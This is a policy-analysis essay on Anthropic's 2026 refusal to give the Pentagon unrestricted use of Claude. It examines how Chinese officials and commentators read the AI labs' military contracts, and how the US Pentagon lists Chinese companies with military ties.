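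Anthropic also benefited from the dispute. Downloads of Claude rose afterward, and the government told Lin that the company's valuation had increased. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the refusal may also have helped it recruit and keep staff. An observer can't tell how much of Amodei's decision was principle and how much was concern for the company's reputation. The difference may matter little for predicting what Anthropic will do next, since the fear of losing employees and customers can also constrain it.

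Anthropic's refusal should make the company look more credible to Beijing, but not friendlier. If the dispute with the Pentagon persuades a Chinese official that Anthropic means what it says, he should also take its support for chip controls and American leadership more seriously. Amodei says that the company also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a step directed against China.

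### What the response says about the government

The government's response matters more to a rival than Anthropic's refusal, because the government decides how to use the models. Anthropic kept both of its limits, so the Pentagon bought from other companies. The June national security directive then made it government policy to reject such limits. A foreign observer who had used Anthropic's limits to predict how the United States would use AI would have had to revise that prediction.

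A complete victory for Anthropic in court would not change this. Lin ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for its criticism, but also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. American law may protect a company's right to refuse, which a foreign government could take as some evidence that American businesses are independent. But the law does not require the military to respect the same limit when it buys from another company.

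Lin thought that Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the punishment. In their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, the D.C. Circuit judges traced it to the refusal itself. If Lin is right, a lab might keep a limit by negotiating quietly, and OpenAI's surveillance clause is some evidence that this can work. But a privately negotiated limit does little to reassure a foreign government. If the D.C. Circuit judges are right, any supplier that insists on a limit takes the same risk, even if it doesn't criticize the government publicly.

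Duffy notices a related weakness in OpenAI's agreement, which OpenAI said it could end if the government broke the terms. Anthropic had also assumed it could walk away, but the government tried to cut it off from its other customers. Duffy concludes that a safety commitment in a military contract can be trusted only as far as the government is willing to respect it. OpenAI's technical controls could help because they don't depend entirely on the customer's honesty, but a rival state can't inspect them.

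The government has only limited power over its suppliers. The Pentagon kept using Claude in Iran after banning it, and officials sought Anthropic's help with Mythos while calling the company a security risk. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that losing access to the best models could hurt the military. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment expected other models to be good enough. If Horowitz is right, a lab far enough ahead could have real influence over how the military uses AI. But so far there is no public sign that Anthropic used Mythos to restore either of its limits on military use.

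### Did Anthropic object to too little?

A skeptic can fairly reply that Anthropic had already accepted almost everything the Pentagon wanted. It supported the military's operational planning and cyber operations, and after the designation Amodei wrote that the company had "much more in common" with the Pentagon than differences. Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that AI companies were still proclaiming "firm red lines" long after they had signed contracts to help build autonomous systems. She thinks this casts doubt on the limits they claim to have set.

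Anthropic insisted on only two narrow exceptions, so the dispute is not good evidence that it opposes military AI. Its refusal is still informative, because it risked a great deal for those exceptions. If anything, their narrowness makes its behavior harder to explain by money alone, because giving way would have made so little practical difference to the company.

The skeptic has a stronger case about what the limits protect. One limit protects Americans from their own government, while the other exists mainly because current models are unreliable, so it could disappear as they improve. Neither was a promise to China, and neither would have stopped the military from using Claude to spy on China or break into its computer networks. A lab that gave up a contract over those uses would have sent Beijing a much clearer message.

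## What Chinese commentators and officials have said

Anthropic's refusal set off a burst of commentary in China in early 2026, far more than the contracts had attracted when the labs signed them. Statements by Chinese writers and officials are the most direct evidence of whether a rival notices the labs' military work and how it interprets that work. But most of these people don't decide Chinese policy, and some work for outlets that exist partly to make the United States look bad.

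### Who is speaking

The foreign and defense ministries come closest to speaking for the government. Their spokespeople give approved answers and sometimes avoid answering. In September 2025, AFP, the French news agency, asked about Anthropic's new ban on Chinese-controlled customers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was "not familiar with the specifics" and objected in general terms to using technology as a weapon (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, 2025). When AFP asked in February 2026 about Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese AI companies, spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I'm not familiar with that" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026).

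A week later, Shenzhen TV, a state broadcaster, asked about the Pentagon's plans for AI-assisted hacking, and Mao had a full reply ready. The ministry had very likely heard of Anthropic's accusations too, so its silence on a subject is weak evidence that it doesn't know about it.

State media are further from power than officials are. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says that Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the broadcaster CCTV, often signals official thinking. The Global Times and China Daily also answer to the party, but they publish outside contributors whose opinions don't commit the party or the papers to a position.

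University experts may have more influence than their titles suggest. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, report that the Tsinghua University center behind their essays does commissioned research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. This work gives the center's scholars a way to reach officials and a reason to stay close to the official line.

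Commercial technology sites write for investors and engineers, and people posting on social media are usually even further from any decision. They can be franker, but censorship still limits them. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu breaks off a thought about communism because he worries that it won't get past the censors.

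An official translation can change a statement's meaning. China's Ministry of National Defense issued *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a bilingual statement on keeping humans in charge of military AI, on March 11, 2026. The English half includes the view that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese half has no such clause and calls only for humans to keep the leading role. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, repeats the stronger wording. Foreign readers would therefore think Beijing had taken a firmer position than the one Chinese readers saw.

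Most of the 2026 commentary available in English comes from two surveys, one by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, and one by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Each organization chose articles it found interesting, and neither counted how many writers held each view, so "many commentators" in their surveys could mean a majority or a vocal few.

### Little reaction when the labs signed

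Chinese reactions from November 2024 to July 2025, when the deals were made, are scarce. China Daily's Asia site carried a Reuters report on OpenAI's award, so the news was available. But no comment on the contracts from those months has been found in the Global Times, the PLA Daily (the Chinese military's newspaper) or the foreign ministry's briefings. A full search of the Chinese-language press might find some.

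The only reaction found from that period is *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot to Defense*, which zhangxinyue (2025) contributed to the Chinese business site TMTPost on July 8. The article calls government demand "a financial lifeline" for many AI companies and describes how OpenAI and Google dropped their earlier limits on military work. It treats the deal as a business story and doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's calls for international cooperation were sincere or what the award meant for talks with China.

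The author also mistook the $200 million ceiling for the size of the deal, an easy mistake to make from the headlines. OpenAI's revenue was large enough that it did not need the award to survive.

Three months later, China Daily published *The rise of the US 'digital-military-industrial complex'* (Shi, 2025), an essay by Shi Bowei, a lecturer at the Communist Party's school in Zhejiang province. Its main examples are Anduril and Palantir. The essay lists Google and Microsoft among the large companies with Pentagon contracts but does not mention OpenAI or Anthropic. Shi knew the field well enough to explain the "other transaction" agreements that the Pentagon had used for its awards to the four labs. He also mentioned the four technology executives whom the US Army had made reserve officers.

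Shi argues that Silicon Valley's military work is a return to its roots, because Pentagon money shaped the internet and GPS. Someone who believes this would learn little from a new defense contract.

Russian commentary is even scarcer, and no statement by a Russian official about the labs' contracts has turned up. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays criticism from the Global Times, so it is better evidence of Chinese opinion than of Moscow's.

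The PLA Daily follows language models closely. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper warned that AI models may endorse a user's mistakes and so harm Chinese operations. This warning is about China's own use of AI. The editors' view of OpenAI's work for the Pentagon remains unknown.

### Two official comments in March 2026

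The closest thing to an official comment on the labs' military work came on March 3, 2026, after reporters had heard that the Pentagon was discussing partnerships with leading AI companies to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied, without naming any company, that the US government "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its geopolitical and military aims.

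Mao blamed Washington for asking and did not accuse the companies of hypocrisy. She also said the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure before AI came along. An official who thinks this way sees the labs as new tools for an existing policy and has little reason to study Altman's or Amodei's character. Her remark was also about a specific plan aimed at China, which is more alarming than an agreement to build unspecified prototypes.

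Eight days later, a reporter asked the defense ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and about American operations in Venezuela and Iran. The ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could make the disaster in *The Terminator* come true. He opposed using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance" and said China was willing to work with other countries on AI governance through the United Nations.

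So by March 2026, the Chinese government had clearly noticed that American technology companies were helping the US military with AI, though neither spokesperson mentioned the 2025 awards. Jiang risked nothing by offering to cooperate, so his offer doesn't prove willingness. But he chose not to claim that American conduct made agreement impossible.

### Victims of their own sales pitch

According to the Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US*, several commentators outside government thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself. To win contracts and favorable rules, American labs tell Washington that their technology is vital to national security. But a government that accepts this argument will also want control over the technology. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. These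 writers found it natural that the Pentagon wouldn't let a private supplier decide how to use something so dangerous.

The researcher Gao Lingyun was harsher, saying that national security had become "a political tool" for making companies serve the government. Others noted that US officials often warn that Chinese law can force companies to help the state, and asked why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can do the same.

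A second common view was that company limits on military use can't last. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a TMTPost writer who predicted that "idealists like Anthropic" would end up under "the wheels of power". Some commentators also cited Anthropic's decision the same month to weaken its promise to pause training dangerous models. That is weak support, since competition from other labs could explain the change.

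This commentary supports part of the common argument, because the writers doubt that a lab's safety promises will hold once the military is involved. But their main evidence is that the government punished a lab for keeping a promise. That has little to do with whether the lab was sincere when it made one, and it would make an honest company look as unreliable to them as a dishonest one. Some also saw a contradiction between designing AI to avoid harming people and selling it to an army. The Atlantic Council attributes this view to "many" writers but names none.

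Some Chinese commentary echoed the many Americans who criticized the Pentagon's judgment. Weijin Research, an independent Chinese firm, had earlier praised Anthropic's emphasis on safety as good for business with companies and governments. After the ban, it quoted the American policy writer Dean Ball and asked whether any technology company was now safe.

The Atlantic Council warns that Beijing has an interest in portraying American AI policy as chaotic, which helps explain why Chinese outlets enjoyed the quarrel so much. But the Council also concludes that the outlets had found a real contradiction.

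### Red lines in both directions

The most favorable reading came from Guancha, a nationalist news and commentary site. One of its columns, Xinzhi Observatory, concluded that Anthropic "draws red lines in both directions." It argued that Amodei fears unconstrained powerful AI in anyone's hands, and that this is why he would both accuse Chinese companies of copying his models and refuse the US military unrestricted use of them.

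This reasoning is close to the approach in signaling theory. The columnist took a costly refusal as evidence of what the company believes and used it to explain the rest of its conduct, including the parts that hurt China. The column portrayed Anthropic as sincere, but no friendlier to China.

Another Guancha column, Guanxin, was much less generous to Anthropic, accusing it of training its models on data taken without permission and then complaining when others copied them. Guancha evidently had no single position on the company, which is a reason not to treat either column as Beijing's opinion.

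*AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* (Yang, 2026), a China Daily article, includes interviews with two Chinese scholars who also took Anthropic's limits seriously. One of them, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, agreed with Amodei that language models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. He also warned that the Pentagon's demands could fuel an arms race and blur the line between commercial and military technology.

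Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that punishing a company for its guardrails encourages others to put contracts before constraints. He saw people's enthusiasm for Claude after the ban as a rejection of "unlimited militarization", not of all defense work. If other Chinese experts make the same distinction, a contract with enforceable limits would bother them less than one without. Sun also considered the lack of "minimal political trust" between great powers one of the biggest obstacles to governing military AI, but he did not blame the labs for it.

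ChinaTalk also included some opinions from Taiwanese commentators, who see China as the threat. Views of the refusal depended heavily on which army a person feared. Hsieh Pei-Shiue, a defense analyst in Taipei, worried that if Anthropic won and other American companies also withdrew from defense work, China could build autonomous weapons without any such restraint. "Would such a world be safer?" he asked.

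### A close reading from Fudan

The most careful Chinese analysis of the contracts is *Drawing the Line* (2026), which Zhang Aoran wrote in June for Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Zhang concentrated on the terms of the agreements. According to press reports, Google's classified deal lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The deal also says that the systems should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, but it gives Google no veto over lawful decisions. Zhang concluded that under such terms a company's restrictions can become "soft principles rather than binding constraints".

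He also noted that buying from eight companies weakens all of them, so the real limits come from the government's own rules. Foreign governments have few ways to check whether those rules are followed, especially when a contractor such as Palantir builds a lab's model into a larger classified system.

These are reasonable conclusions, and many American critics have reached them too. Zhang was also fair to the Pentagon, accepting that a company's veto could disrupt a mission and would hand security decisions to unelected people. He discussed the strike on an Iranian school but declined to blame AI for it because the public evidence was too thin.

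Zhang came closer than anyone else in this section to comparing a lab's contracts with its statements, but he considered only its promises about military use and did not discuss the labs' calls for international cooperation. He complained that outsiders cannot tell whether those promises are working. Better records and independent audits would partly address that complaint, even if the labs kept all their defense contracts.

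His references also show how a Chinese analyst learns about these deals. Only two of the 45 link to Chinese websites, and nearly all the others link to American government pages, Western news reports and foreign research.

### What Chinese writers hold against Anthropic

ChinaTalk reports that Beijing sees Anthropic as the most hawkish AI company. Pentagon awards can't explain why Beijing singles out Anthropic, because all four labs won similar ones in 2025. The military's reported use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran might explain some of it, but Chinese writers mostly give other reasons.

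The first is Anthropic's September 2025 ban on serving companies that Chinese entities control, wherever they are based. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* quotes the company's explanation that such firms could build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". Amodei had by then called publicly for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025).

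The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that an Anthropic executive expected the ban to affect revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If the figure was $200 million, Anthropic gave up a hundred times what the Pentagon had committed to it two months earlier. The ban is a hostile signal, and a costly one in the strict sense, because a company that didn't care about the rivalry with China would have kept the customers. A careful observer in Beijing should therefore learn much more about Anthropic's attitude to China from the ban than from the contract.

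The real cost may have been lower, since some Chinese companies got around the ban. The Financial Times found that Ant Financial had used Claude through overseas subsidiaries and cloud providers, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic's work for the Pentagon evidently hadn't put these customers off, though engineers' choice of a coding tool is weak evidence of what Chinese diplomats think.

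*Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025) appeared in Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper. It calls the ban ideological and denies that foreign companies use American technology to serve their militaries. It also brings up Anthropic's claims about chip smuggling from earlier that year, but it omits the obvious retort that Anthropic itself had just taken a military contract.

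This silence is some evidence that the contract didn't bother the reporters, and invented numbers can illustrate how much. Suppose a writer who held the contract against Anthropic would have mentioned it in such an article 60 percent of the time, and a writer who didn't would have mentioned it 10 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of silence is then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A reader who thought it 50 percent likely that the contract bothered these reporters would lower that to about 31 percent. The reporters may also have left the contract out for tactical reasons, because mentioning it would have invited questions about Chinese companies' work for their own military.

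The next complaint concerns distillation, or training one AI model on another's outputs. On February 23, 2026, the day before Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese commentators called the accusation "the thief crying thief". The technology news site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic was invoking a Chinese threat to help itself in the contract talks, though any such attempt had failed within a week.

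On this theory, Anthropic attacked Chinese companies to please a military customer, so the contract matters as a motive. This charge is more specific than hypocrisy, and it would apply to any lab that needs political support in Washington. But Anthropic had long opposed Chinese access to advanced technology, including while its relations with the Pentagon were good, so the contract talks aren't needed to explain the accusation.

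In May 2026, Anthropic published a policy paper urging the US government to take tougher measures to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) says the company should have been calling for dialogue and describes the timing as inexplicable. Trump and Xi met in Beijing that same month and agreed to start talks on AI.

### One essay, two messages

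Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 comes close to a natural experiment because it contained two messages that took him equal effort to write. He called for slowing AI development, which is a message about safety, and for limits on China so that the United States could keep its lead. If Chinese observers simply ignored statements not backed by action, they should have ignored both.

Within two days of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's warning about Chinese AI, China's foreign ministry had called it "fearmongering", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times then published an article quoting experts who condemned him. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) summarizes the article, in which Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, calls the proposals biased and contradictory.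 Liu Shaoshan, a director at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, suspects that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

Chinese critics took Amodei at his word when he sounded hostile but looked for a commercial motive when he talked about safety. This pattern fits the negativity bias in the American survey experiments better than the idea that governments trust deeds over words. The comparison is imperfect because a foreign ministry has to answer an attack on its country but doesn't have to welcome a compliment. Amodei had also made his safety proposal depend on the American lead, so a Chinese reader could hardly accept the proposal without also accepting that lead.

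Officials seem to have had a more practical worry in private. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes Chinese fears about a powerful model that China can't use. People familiar with the officials' thinking told Bloomberg that the officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. These accounts are secondhand, but they may be closer to decision-makers' views than anything in the newspapers. The officials they describe resemble the intelligence agencies that Yarhi-Milo studied, which judged a rival mainly by what it could do.

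In an August 30 post, Yuyuantantian said that Anthropic had caught "the American disease" and set out terms for the coming AI talks. It said the United States had to prove, before any substantive discussion, that its own AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also accused Claude of secretly monitoring its users and described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept an order partly designed by American companies. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Yuyuantantian asked the labs to give up their defense contracts.

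Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He fears a future in which a few companies control most of the world's resources. Winning or losing a Pentagon contract would do little to change his view.

### Five essays from Tsinghua

None of the five essays in the June 2026 Tsinghua collection mentions the labs' contracts with the Pentagon, though all five discuss AI in the United States and China and one deals entirely with its military uses. If the contracts had made Chinese experts give up on cooperation, the collection would be a likely place for them to say so, because its contributors take part in Track II dialogue, meaning talks between scholars, former officials and other non-officials of rival states. The Tsinghua center and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of these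 talks on AI and security since 2019.

Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, objects to American talk of "winning the AI race" and to Washington's treatment of export controls and investment restrictions as matters of national security. But she concludes that the two countries should cooperate on safety, because AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons would threaten both. She proposes joint discussions on testing and better communication about major incidents.

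Qi Haotian of Peking University, who wrote the military essay, is less hopeful about competition. He thinks neither country will make concessions over military AI on its own initiative, and that each new deployment pushes the other side to spend at least as much. This suggests the contracts might do harm in a different way, by encouraging the Chinese military to buy more AI without changing anyone's opinion of Altman or Amodei. But Qi also credits the Pentagon with real restraint, citing its directive on human judgment in autonomous weapons, and he sees shared military danger as a reason for the two countries to talk.

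Dong Ting writes in her essay on disinformation that when trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. She doesn't connect this to secret contracts, but it could apply to them, since the blacked-out pages in the labs' agreements leave a lot unclear.

The table covers ten of the Chinese texts, chosen because their full wording or a detailed account of them is available.

| Date | Source | Subject | Mentions the labs' military work? |
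|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | TMTPost | OpenAI's Pentagon award | Yes |
| September 2025 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies | No |
| September 2025 | Liang and Hu | The same ban | No |
| October 2025 | Shi | Technology companies in the US defense market | Google's, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's |
| March 2026 | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | AI-assisted hacking | Yes, without naming a company |
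| March 2026 | China's Ministry of National Defense | Unrestricted military use of AI | Only in the reporter's question |
| March 2026 | Yang | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Yes |
| June 2026 | Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | Limits on US military AI | Yes |
| June 2026 | Xiao and colleagues | US-China relations on AI | No |
| August 2026 | Yuyuantantian, as reported by Bloomberg | Terms for AI talks | Not in Bloomberg's account |

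These writers and officials discussed the labs' military work when the news was already about the American military, but not when explaining their objections to Anthropic or what cooperation with the United States would require. Ten texts are too few to settle the matter, but propagandists looking for reasons to reject cooperation could have cited the contracts and generally gave other reasons.

Sun Chenghao has expressed both views. In March he told China Daily that Washington was teaching companies to put contracts before constraints. In the June collection, he recommended that the two countries extend their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other strategic systems and work together on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. He obviously knew about the labs' defense work but had not given up on an agreement.

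Sun and his colleagues had reasons to be upbeat, however. Their center exists partly to keep the dialogue going, they were writing in English, and the two presidents had just agreed to official talks. A scholar who thought the contracts had ruined the chances of cooperation might not have said so in that collection. He could have said it more freely in an internal memo to the foreign ministry, which outsiders can't read.

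## How Washington judges Chinese companies with military ties

Outsiders can't read Chinese officials' internal messages about OpenAI or Anthropic, but the US government publishes some of its reasoning about Chinese companies. Each year the Pentagon has to name the "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States and give a reason for each. A company that sues can force it to reveal more, and several companies sued in 2026. The records show how one government weighs a technology company's ties to a rival army against what the company says about itself.

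### Military-civil fusion

The Pentagon's list is a response to military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military-linked state firms to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced fusion under its present name in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defense policy. Xi also wants the military to draw on civilian firms, partly by letting more of them compete for defense contracts.

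Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 does not mention it but has similar goals, according to Asia Times. The Pentagon still worries that fusion gives the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), access to technology from organizations that "appear to be civilian entities", according to a press release quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*. A company's civilian appearance won't reassure officials who share this worry.

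### The legal tests

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies in 1998. The current law is Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. To be listed under it, a company must do business in the United States and meet one of two tests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia sets out both tests in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

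A company meets one test if any of certain Chinese state bodies owns or controls it, if it acts as that body's agent, or if the two are "affiliated". Congress added the last criterion in December 2024 and defined "affiliated" as "in close formal or informal association". The bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security, the industry ministry (MIIT), the commission that supervises state-owned companies (SASAC) and an agency that coordinates defense research (SASTIND).

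The other test covers "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can qualify by knowingly accepting state help through programs connected to military industrial planning, by being in a military-civil fusion zone, or by holding a license for military production. Affiliation with some of the same state bodies also counts.

Neither test depends on what a company's leaders want or what limits they put on the use of their products. If China copied the law and replaced the Chinese agencies in it with American ones, all four labs that won Pentagon awards in 2025 would probably qualify for the list, and Anthropic's two prohibitions would not keep it off.

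Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from buying directly from companies on its list of Chinese firms with military ties, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Other laws cut listed companies off from some contracts and funding at the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The Pentagon also can't do business with a firm whose lobbyists represent a listed company.

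Listed companies can still sell to American consumers and businesses, but many customers stop buying before any law requires it. WuXi AppTec, which researches and manufactures drugs for other companies, earned about 70 percent of its 2025 revenue in the United States. Several customers had canceled or paused work within weeks of its listing. The drone maker DJI, by contrast, remained the market leader after years on the list.

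### The 2026 list

The Pentagon posted a new list on February 13, 2026, and withdrew it within about an hour without explanation. Bloomberg Government's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China’s Military* (2026) points out that Trump was preparing to visit China at the time. The Pentagon published the list again on June 8, after the summit. If diplomacy caused the delay, the date of a listing is a poor guide to when the Pentagon decided on it.

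The June list has 188 entries, according to Stempel and Chiacu (2026). WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the Pentagon removed ten companies because they did not operate in the United States. None of the ten was removed for persuading the Pentagon that it had no military ties.

The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) confirms that the list includes Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The table gives the published grounds for these three and four others.

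| Company | State bodies to which the Pentagon ties it | Other published grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | SASAC, MIIT | None |
| Baidu | SASAC, MIIT | None |
| BYD | SASAC, MIIT | Military-civil fusion zone |
| Tencent | PLA | None |
| DJI | SASAC, MIIT, People's Armed Police | "Single Champion" and other state awards, fusion zone |
| JOUAV | MIIT, PLA | "Little Giant" state award, fusion zone |
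| Geosun | SASAC, SASTIND, PLA | Military production license |

Alibaba and Baidu are on a US list of "Chinese military companies", but their published entries contain no claim that either has a tie to the PLA. The entries are identical except for the names, and neither contains details of the company's association with SASAC or MIIT. A large Chinese internet company can hardly avoid dealing with MIIT, the ministry that regulates its industry.

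None of the published entries cites a contract with the Chinese military, though contracts may lie behind some of the claimed affiliations, such as JOUAV's with the PLA. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Asia Times, a White House memo made a much more serious accusation against Alibaba, alleging that it gave the PLA customer data and technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba denied it. The Pentagon may be relying on classified evidence of this kind, or it may have found the ministry connection easier to defend in court.

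### What the Pentagon counted as evidence

WuXi's lawsuit revealed an internal Pentagon report, dated May 29, 2026, that gave three reasons for listing the company. The first was that a state-owned aircraft manufacturer held 5.32 percent of WuXi through an investment fund. In fact, 5.32 percent was the share of the fund's own money invested in WuXi stock. WuXi calculated that this holding was worth about $200,000, or 0.001 percent of the company, whereas a 5.32 percent stake would have cost about $850 million.

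The other two reasons rested on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies. The Pentagon believed that WuXi had run studies with SASTIND-supervised universities and a PLA hospital, but the table lists WuXi only as a third-party laboratory. Drug companies had applied for most of the approvals, and Novo Nordisk, a European company, had applied for the study at the PLA hospital. The University of Michigan had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities. Judge James Boasberg wrote that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

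On August 7, Boasberg blocked the designation while the case continued. The Pentagon took WuXi off the list in November but kept the right to put it back, according to Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026).

DJI had less success in its challenge to an earlier listing. The Pentagon's main public evidence was that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, a status that brings tax breaks and subsidies. DJI replied that it had never received any help through the award. Judge Bradley Garcia of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's inference, based on a news article about the benefits, that DJI had received such help (Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*).

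The same article reported 1,636 of these centers, and DJI claimed that Volkswagen and Nissan had them too. If so, the award is weak evidence that a company serves the Chinese military, because ordinary manufacturers also receive it. The court did not examine the claim, since the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every similar company before listing one. But it sent part of the case back to the lower court because the Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, and the lower court had supplied its own reasons.

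### What the companies' denials were worth

WuXi first briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024 and told them in writing that it had never received money from the PLA. It was not on the next list, in January 2025, so the denial may have helped. After Congress widened the law, WuXi asked for another meeting in 2025 and got one in November. By then Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had already told Congress that WuXi belonged on the list. WuXi wrote to Feinberg on June 8, 2026, and the Pentagon listed it a few hours later, giving the same one-sentence justification it had given in February.

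Alibaba also spent months answering questions and supplying evidence before its listing, according to Quartz (2026). It then sued, arguing that its board is independent and that no director has a military affiliation. In October it won an injunction against the lobbying restriction (Morningstar, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*, 2026), but the court has not yet ruled on the listing.

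In DJI's case, Garcia dismissed the company's denial as a "self-serving assertion by counsel", but he did not find that DJI was lying. Courts review the evidence an agency had when it made its decision, and a statement in a lawyer's brief isn't evidence.

Four days later, the same court ruled that before listing Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, the Pentagon should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Pentagon had argued that advance notice might help companies hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new firms. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD*, saw no specific reason to expect this of Hesai, which already knew the Pentagon was watching it. But the general worry is reasonable, and Jervis would have recognized it, because companies that know which ties count against them have a reason to disguise them.

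The Pentagon was right to give a bare denial little weight, because a company that worked for the PLA would issue one too. But WuXi also offered to answer questions about its ownership, which officials could have checked. Officials misread the hard evidence and overstated the fund's stake in WuXi several thousandfold, and distrusting what companies say did not prevent this. Chinese observers can make the same kind of mistake, as TMTPost did with the ceiling on OpenAI's award, and TMTPost had far fewer staff than the Pentagon to check its figure.

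### Who sells AI to the Chinese military

Military contracts are better evidence of who supplies the PLA, and some are public. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and the study concentrates on the 338 that won two or more.

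Of those 338, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that don't report being state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. Two-thirds of these vendors had started since 2010. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000 where the notice gave a price, compared with $170,000 for nontraditional vendors and $161,000 for research institutions. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system.

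So private companies do supply the PLA with AI, as Washington suspects, although the old defense groups still dominate the expensive work. The study can't show that military-civil fusion caused this. It also leaves out classified contracts, and many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have unreported indirect ties to the state.

The Chinese contracts are small by American standards. The Pentagon committed nearly $2 million to each US lab at signing, about 12 times the average nontraditional vendor's contract. The 2,090 notices with prices total $535.5 million, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the four labs' awards. A Chinese official who judged military ties by contract value would find the American labs at least as compromised as most companies in CSET's data.

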